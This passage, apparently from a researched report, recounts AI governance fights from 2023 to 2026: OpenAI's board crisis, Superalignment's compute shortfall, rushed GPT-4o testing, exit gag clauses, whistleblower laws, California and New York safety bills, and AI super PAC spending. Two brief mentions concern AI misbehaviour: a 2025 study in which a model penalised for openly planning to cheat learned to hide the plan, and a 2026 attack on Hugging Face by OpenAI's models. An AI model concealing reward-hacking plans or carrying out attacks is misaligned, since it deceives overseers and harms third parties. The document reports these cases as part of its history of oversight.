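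A better-prepared board might have won. If Murati had backed it publicly and the directors had presented documented examples on the first day, Microsoft would have had a harder choice. The directors did get some concessions from Altman, who had to accept an investigation and a board he had not chosen alone.

### The effect on safety advocates

The board lost most of its independence from Altman when the three directors left. Neither Taylor nor Summers had a background in AI safety, and OpenAI did not appoint a director who did until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024. Sutskever never resumed his old role and left in May 2024, during a wave of resignations by safety staff. Paul Christiano, another safety specialist, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.

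The episode also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and talent into reducing AI risk. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and McCauley had sat on the board of one of its main charities. Online critics called the directors a cult, and Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI in 2019, attacked their "religion". D'Angelo and Sutskever did not belong to the movement, and the complaints about Altman had come from his own executives. But the movement was already in disgrace because one of its biggest donors, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted of fraud two weeks before. Accelerationists came to use the firing as a standard example of what happened when people worried about extinction got power over a company.

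### Whether companies can govern themselves

Toner and McCauley stood by their decision but lost faith in self-governance of the kind OpenAI had tried, and wanted governments to regulate AI companies. They wrote that "even with every advantage", such self-governance "will not suffice", as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). In a TED talk that spring, Toner also called for outside auditors, so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop.

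Others thought the directors were blaming the system for their own mistakes. Wade and Bach (2023), two professors of management, saw "an air of desperate amateurishness" in the affair. The review supports them on several points, finding that the board acted in haste, gave key stakeholders no notice and never let Altman answer the complaints. Taylor and Summers replied to Toner and McCauley that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

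Another objection was democratic. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* called it alarming that four unaccountable people, who gave only vague explanations, could decide the future of such an important company. This objection would apply even if they had handled the firing well.

The directors' incompetence explains much of what went wrong, but the governance model was also weak. Any board that has to overrule investors, staff and a popular chief executive will be under pressure and have incomplete information. If it can succeed only by doing everything right, it is a fragile safeguard. A regulator could also be slow or badly informed, but OpenAI's employees could not have forced a regulator to resign by threatening to move to Microsoft.

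Lawfare drew a more limited lesson, that companies should better protect internal overseers from the profit motive and from the managers they oversee. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in control when it restructured in October 2025, but the nonprofit now also holds shares in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The nonprofit's directors can still dismiss the chief executive, but doing so could now wipe out much of the nonprofit's wealth.

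## Resignations, non-disparagement agreements and whistleblowing at OpenAI, 2024

OpenAI's safety researchers lost their most senior ally when Ilya Sutskever never went back to work after Sam Altman returned to the company in November 2023. Sutskever and Jan Leike had led a team called Superalignment, which OpenAI created in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. OpenAI said at the time that it had no solution to this problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

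### The promise of computing power

OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20 percent. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person who knew the team's work said the promise could have meant 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

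Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got anything close to the computing power it was promised. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more mid-quarter could ask for "flex" capacity. Managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, while another said it had existed from the start. With Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough standing in the company to win these arguments.

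Kahn's sources were anonymous, and few AI researchers think they have enough computing power, but Leike also complained publicly of "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. In the company's defence, when it dissolved the team it still had more than three years to keep its promise.

Superalignment did finish some research. In a paper from December 2023, the team used a weak model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a smarter machine. The strong model outperformed the weak one but fell short of what it could do with proper training. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team had more ambitious ideas that it lacked the computing power to try.

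OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on May 14, 2024, the day after it launched its GPT-4o model. Leike resigned the same week, and on May 17 he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In closing posts quoted by Goldman (2024), he told his colleagues he was counting on them to "ship" a change of culture. OpenAI then disbanded their Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

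Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This strategy is defensible, but OpenAI had publicly taken the opposite view ten months earlier. After five senators asked about the computing promise that summer, Altman wrote that OpenAI would give at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". Under that wording, OpenAI could count product tests and content filters it needed anyway toward the 20 percent.

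### A week to test GPT-4o

The testing that Altman and Brockman now emphasised had just gone badly. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework it had adopted in December 2023. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one employee said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

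OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. A member of its preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, although it was "just not the best way to do it". He also said that he and senior executives had agreed in April that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already checked.

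The fallback weakens the charge that the tests were only for show. Even the unhappy employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and OpenAI later rated its risk as medium, which was low enough for release. But the Safety Advisory Group had little time to study the results, and a tester who found something ambiguous would have had to argue for delaying a launch whose date was already fixed. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days.

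### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release that included a non-disparagement clause. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who saw the agreement, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison that it forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement existed would violate it. Technology companies often pay staff largely in equity, a stake in the business that vests, or becomes the employee's own, over several years. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

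The secrecy clause helped the arrangement last, because people who had signed could not explain why they were silent. Their former colleagues might not learn of the terms until they too resigned. In two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave the departing employee seven days to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He told Vox he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". Because he had not signed, he was free to describe what OpenAI had asked of him.

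Piper's first story on the agreements appeared around May 18. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called himself "genuinely embarrassed" and said he had not known about the provision. On May 22 Piper published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. They included incorporation papers dated April 10, 2023, which Altman had signed, according to Business Insider. Gizmodo reported that other senior executives had signed documents with similar terms. Altman could have signed without reading the clause, but it is harder to believe that the whole leadership missed it.

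The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted one exception, for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. A spokesperson told CNBC, whose report NBC Los Angeles carried, that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

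Altman said OpenAI was already revising the paperwork, and it may well have planned to drop the clause for future leavers. But it did not release the people who had already signed until Piper published the documents, less than a week after her first story. OpenAI still had some power over former staff, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and OpenAI decided who could take part in the sales it organised. In June, after CNBC reported on this, OpenAI promised former employees the same terms as current ones.

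### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter criticising the industry, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

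The signers argued that AI companies knew far more about the risks than they had to disclose, and that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. But no law yet covered many of the dangers that worried the signers, including loss of control of AI systems, so an employee who disclosed one might have no protection.

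The signers asked companies to accept four principles. A company would not forbid criticism about risk in its contracts, or use critics' vested equity to punish them. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as people protected trade secrets. It would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They agreed that staff should try the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

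OpenAI had already conceded most of the first principle. It replied to the letter that it welcomed debate and that employees could use an anonymous hotline announced in March. It had also formed a Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, as VentureBeat noted, but Altman sat on it until September. An employee worried about Altman's decisions would not have found either channel very independent.

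In July the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. SEC rules prohibit companies from obstructing people from reporting possible violations of securities law. The complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards that the government pays whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already changed its exit terms. The SEC rarely confirms that it is investigating, so outsiders could not tell how seriously it took the complaint. The whistleblowers also gave their letter to the SEC to Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long record of defending whistleblowers, who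 took up the issue.

### What became policy and what became law

In July 2024, Anthropic also admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns. It included a similar promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anonymous reporting made slower progress. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 it was still the only leading AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. California's SB 53 has required large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel since January 2026. Neither the policy nor the law created the independent body of experts that the signers wanted.

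It is unclear whether companies now tolerate open criticism. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections were unrelated. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that coworkers who see this may keep quiet.

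The signers' request to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort has made no progress. OpenAI's policy and SB 53 cover reports made inside the company or to the authorities, but not leaks to the press. Companies have reason to refuse, since a leaker may misjudge the danger or reveal valuable research.

### Proposals for a federal law

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by his office, cited restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. The "substantial and specific" standard has covered federal employees for decades. The bill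 would also stop companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who foresaw the danger and warned the government. SB 53 might not have helped, because the danger would have had to meet its definition of a catastrophic risk.

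Twenty-two groups backed Chuck Grassley's bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to Grassley's office. In June 2026, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed no action on the bill since its referral to that committee 13 months earlier. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors.

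Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also included whistleblower protections in their draft Great American AI Act. But the draft would restrict some state AI laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so safety advocates might have to give up stronger state rules to get these protections. In late August 2026, more than two years after the "Right to Warn" letter, all of these were still proposals.

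### Where the safety staff went

Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left by August 2024. The figure depends on whose work counts. OpenAI closed another team that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The team had advised on the company's and the world's readiness for AGI. OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 to promote the company's founding purpose and disbanded it early in 2026, when it had seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

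Most of the people who left kept working on AI safety. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to continue much the same research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over some of Leike's responsibilities, followed him in August. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project.

The field as a whole therefore lost less than OpenAI did. OpenAI continued to publish useful safety research, including a 2025 study that found that penalising a model for openly planning to cheat could teach it to hide the plan. Senior people who are willing to argue with the chief executive are harder to replace. Anthropic's founders had left in 2020 and 2021, and OpenAI had now lost a second group of likely dissenters. If OpenAI is the first to build a dangerous system, Leike's research at Anthropic may help OpenAI technically, but he will not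 take part in deciding whether to release the system.

### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

OpenAI could drop the exit terms without giving up much. It said it had never used its power to cancel equity, and no rival would gain if it gave up that power. By contrast, keeping its promise to the Superalignment team would have taken scarce processors away from products, and giving testers another month might have delayed a launch.

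The exit terms were also easy to understand. People could object to a company threatening to take back pay its employees had already earned, whatever they thought about superintelligence. An employment lawyer quoted by Vox called the threat "egregious and unusual". Piper had the documents, so OpenAI could not dispute the facts, whereas it could dispute what counted as 20 percent of its computing power.

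The threat also affected employees who had no interest in AI safety. Six months after many staff had rallied to Altman with a share sale at stake, they learned that the company might take their equity when they left. OpenAI could do without a few safety researchers, but it would have struggled to recruit engineers who did not trust it to pay them.

In April 2025, twelve former employees used their new freedom to speak by filing a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In an accompanying declaration quoted by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said he had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's practices.

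## The fight over California's AI safety bill and the industry's political response, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, a safety bill that OpenAI opposed. They wrote that Sam Altman had often called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it." Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was one of its three sponsors. Until then safety advocates had mostly asked companies for promises, but SB 1047 would have let the state's attorney general sue them.

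### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Probably no model on the market was that large yet. The bill also covered models made by spending more than $10 million on further training of a covered model.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause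 or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

From 2026, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the size threshold.

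The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, without making them automatically responsible for whatever their models did. It would also have required them to be able to shut down a model, but only the copies they still controlled. Michigan Public (2024) described both provisions more broadly, reporting that the bill would have made companies liable for harms caused by AI models and obliged them to build a "kill switch". The attorney general could have sought fines only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but could have asked a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. Fines would have been capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, so a company that had spent $1 billion on that computing power would have risked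 a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation.

### How the bill changed

Legislators amended the bill at least nine times between March and August, according to the bill's text and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). At first, Wiener wanted developers to make a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model did not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, according to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. Nobody could reliably show this before training a model. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen the process, and an executive who lied in a certification could have faced a perjury charge.

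In June, Wiener added the $100 million minimum and exempted copies of a model outside the developer's control from the shutdown duty. Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill only with further changes. It wanted the state to punish companies that caused disasters but let companies decide how to prevent them. Wiener accepted much of this in August. He removed the new agency and the perjury provision, restricted the fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. As Anthropic had asked, courts would also consider the quality of a company's safety protocol when judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

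Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". This was lukewarm support, given that the company had just obtained most of what it wanted. Its requests had some merit, since a small new agency would have struggled to write good technical rules for a field that changed every few months. Their main drawback was that the state lost most of its power to penalise recklessness before it hurt anyone.

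### The arguments of the companies and their staff

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Leaving those risks to the federal government is reasonable, but Congress was not close to passing a law to address them. OpenAI's argument about innovation and engineers is weaker, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices were.

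Meta had a more specific objection because it gave away the weights of its models. Under the bill, a copy that someone else had modified cheaply still counted as a derivative of the original, so Meta would have had to take reasonable care over what strangers might do with its models after removing the safeguards. Supporters thought this was right, but opponents feared that companies would stop publishing large models.

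That fear also explains why start-ups joined the opposition to a bill that exempted almost all of them. Many built their products on free models from larger companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in hundreds of start-ups, led much of the campaign. Some opponents warned that developers might go to prison, but only someone who lied to the state under oath faced that risk. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose own start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill would harm American innovation.

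Musk called supporting the bill "a tough call". It would have applied to his own company, xAI, but he was also suing OpenAI and had little reason to spare it the same burden. On September 9, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill. They had less leverage than the Google staff who fought Project Maven, because Newsom didn't employ them and would lose nothing if they quit.

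### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it put strict rules on even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

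Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and thought the state might well have to legislate alone. He noted that it had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had publicly expressed concern about a "chilling effect" on open models.

The danger of small models is a poor reason to reject rules for large ones, because lawmakers could add rules for small models too. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz did not "buy for a second" that Newsom thought the bill too narrow, and pointed to heavy lobbying. The law Newsom signed a year later also covered only large models, which supports this suspicion. It does not prove that lobbyists changed his mind, since he may have preferred lighter rules from the start.

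### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of researchers to propose better guardrails. Li, its best-known leader, had vocally opposed SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended much of what safety advocates wanted, though they had reason to expect little from it. It called for public disclosure of safety practices, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also argued that companies' assurances were not enough without a way to verify them.

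Wiener wrote those ideas into a new bill, SB 53. An early draft required independent audits starting in 2030, but he dropped them before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. During the same period, it subpoenaed Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

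SB 1047 would have let the state stop a company from releasing a model that was too dangerous, while SB 53 mainly holds a company to the safety framework it writes for itself.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote it with a state senator. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble SB 53. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for the companies the law covers.

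| | SB 1047 | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10^26 operations, with revenue over $500 million | Large developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
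| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

In July 2026, less than two years after Newsom's veto, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two, but from 2028 it also requires yearly independent audits, a part of SB 1047 that California had dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits.

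### The accelerationists

Opponents of safety rules had an ideology before they had a campaign fund. In 2022 a group of mostly anonymous Twitter users began to promote "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocked effective altruism. Its best-known founder was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and posted as Beff Jezos. The founders argued that life tends to become more intelligent and capture more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that trying to steer it from above will do more harm than good.

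Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, expressed similar ideas in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because it would delay cures and other inventions, and likened the resulting deaths to murder. He listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he opposed, grouping together two sets of critics who had attacked each other over the pause letter that spring.

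The argument about lost lives deserves a serious answer, because a year's delay to a good cancer drug would kill many people. But it supports fast development only if the risk from AI is small, which Andreessen mostly assumed. If the risk is real, concern for lives could support slow development instead. SB 1047 also didn't cover medical software or other modest systems.

In December 2023 his partner, Ben Horowitz, announced that the firm would give money to politicians who favoured technology and oppose those who wanted to hold it back. Wiener had not yet introduced SB 1047. The firm was already one of the largest donors to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, which is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish critics of its industry and reward supporters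 in both parties, giving AI investors a method to copy.

### Attempts to block the states

The companies' simplest way to avoid a growing number of state laws was pre-emption, a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. Many Republicans had turned against it because their own states had laws protecting children and artists from AI.

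Republican leaders in Congress tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), and failed again. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order could not repeal state laws, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

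By mid-2026, some members of Congress were offering federal safety rules in exchange for pre-empting state laws, including Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, in their June draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's three-year block on state laws could cover all three state laws on frontier developers. An FAQ from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) also listed among the affected laws a California law that makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. AI ethics researchers had been asking for that kind of disclosure since at least 2023.

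LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far and still thought Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers. The sponsors took some of this advice. On July 23 Obernolte introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, with five cosponsors, including Trahan. It would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, had criticised the June draft. Its US policy director, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date". (Senator Bernie Sanders wanted far more, and proposed a bill to pause AI.)

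### Leading the Future and its rivals

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies launched a super PAC network called Leading the Future in August 2025, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act were awaiting decisions. It began with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

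A few months later, former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who favour stronger safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That condition matters less than it appears to, because a political group that is given money for policy advertising can spend its other donations on candidates.

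Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, as its first target. Defeating him would have discouraged other state legislators from writing bills like the RAISE Act. The network's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, and said little about AI regulation. Yet one of Palantir's founders was among the network's backers. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the year, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

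Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had succeeded in defeating the author of a safety law, but Lasher also supported safety rules and had campaigned on AI safety.

After that the AI groups became cautious. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, explains that small gifts to candidates who are sure to win reward loyalty and improve a group's win rate. Fairshake advertised a 92 percent success rate for 2026, but it won only 10 of 18 competitive races.

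The table shows results from the closer contests where AI groups spent money, with figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a group promoting data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
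| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
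| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

AI super PACs spent a combined $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. According to Stan, Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The results are weaker evidence about the politics of AI safety than either network might like. Democrats won control of both houses, as Chow (2026) noted in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so most Republicans in close races would have struggled whoever paid for their advertisements. The Republicans backed by Public First also did badly. Voters were angry about data centres, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and the winner in South Carolina called her opponent "Data Center Darline". But people who oppose data centres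 because of noise or possible increases in their electricity bills do not necessarily worry about losing control of AI, and politicians could satisfy them without passing any rules on model testing.

### Weaker laws and a richer opposition

The fight over SB 1047 led to a weaker law, SB 53, and left the opposition stronger. The link between the two bills is unusually clear, because Newsom promised an alternative in his veto message, commissioned the report, and then signed a bill that the same senator had based on its advice. New York and Illinois then built on California's text. Without SB 1047, California would probably still have passed some AI law by 2026, but that law might well have dealt with deepfakes or hiring software and left catastrophic risk to Congress.

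A more modest bill might have become law in 2024, a year before SB 53. Several companies had already published safety frameworks, and a requirement to follow them would have been hard to oppose. But SB 53 looked moderate partly because people remembered SB 1047, an example of how a radical flank can make a later proposal easier to accept. Anthropic had negotiated over SB 1047 for months, but endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

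SB 1047 was only partly responsible for the opposition. Horowitz announced his firm's political plans before the bill existed, and Fairshake's success in 2024 would have tempted AI investors to copy it anyway. But the bill showed them how close a state could come to regulating their largest models, since it needed only the governor's signature to become law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the groups' aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who write them.

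So far the industry has done better in private than in public. The Senate voted almost unanimously against pre-empting state AI laws, and the industry's spending on the November 2026 elections achieved little. Its main victories came from two Democratic governors, Newsom and Hochul, who each removed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models after the state legislature had voted for it.

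## The fight over OpenAI's restructuring and its subpoenas to critics, 2024 to 2026

State officials already had some power over OpenAI without a new law like SB 1047, because a charity controlled the company and attorneys general supervise charities. In December 2024, three months after Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended most of that supervision.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

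Since 2019 the nonprofit's board had controlled the business through a subsidiary that had to put OpenAI's mission before profit. The new plan would turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public goal. A PBC's directors must balance that goal against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and pay for charitable work in "health care, education, and science", but would no longer run OpenAI.

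OpenAI wanted to restructure because it needed investors. It told a court that its main competitors could all offer ordinary shares, and that its own recent backers had insisted on terms that let them withhold or reclaim their money if it failed to simplify its structure.

Critics objected that almost nobody can enforce a public benefit corporation's public goal. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, only large shareholders can sue over it, and no reported case shows that any have. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could take the nonprofit's directors to court for putting investors ahead of the public. If OpenAI had built a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, the old structure would have required the directors to follow the mission even if holding the model back cost billions of dollars. Under the plan, they would have had to consider the shareholders' losses,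 and no public official could have challenged their decision on the mission's behalf.

### Musk and the former employees

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He had helped found it and given it $38 million, but left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using money given for a public purpose for private ends. Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which the board rejected. In March the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, declined to halt the restructuring while the case continued, but offered an early trial.

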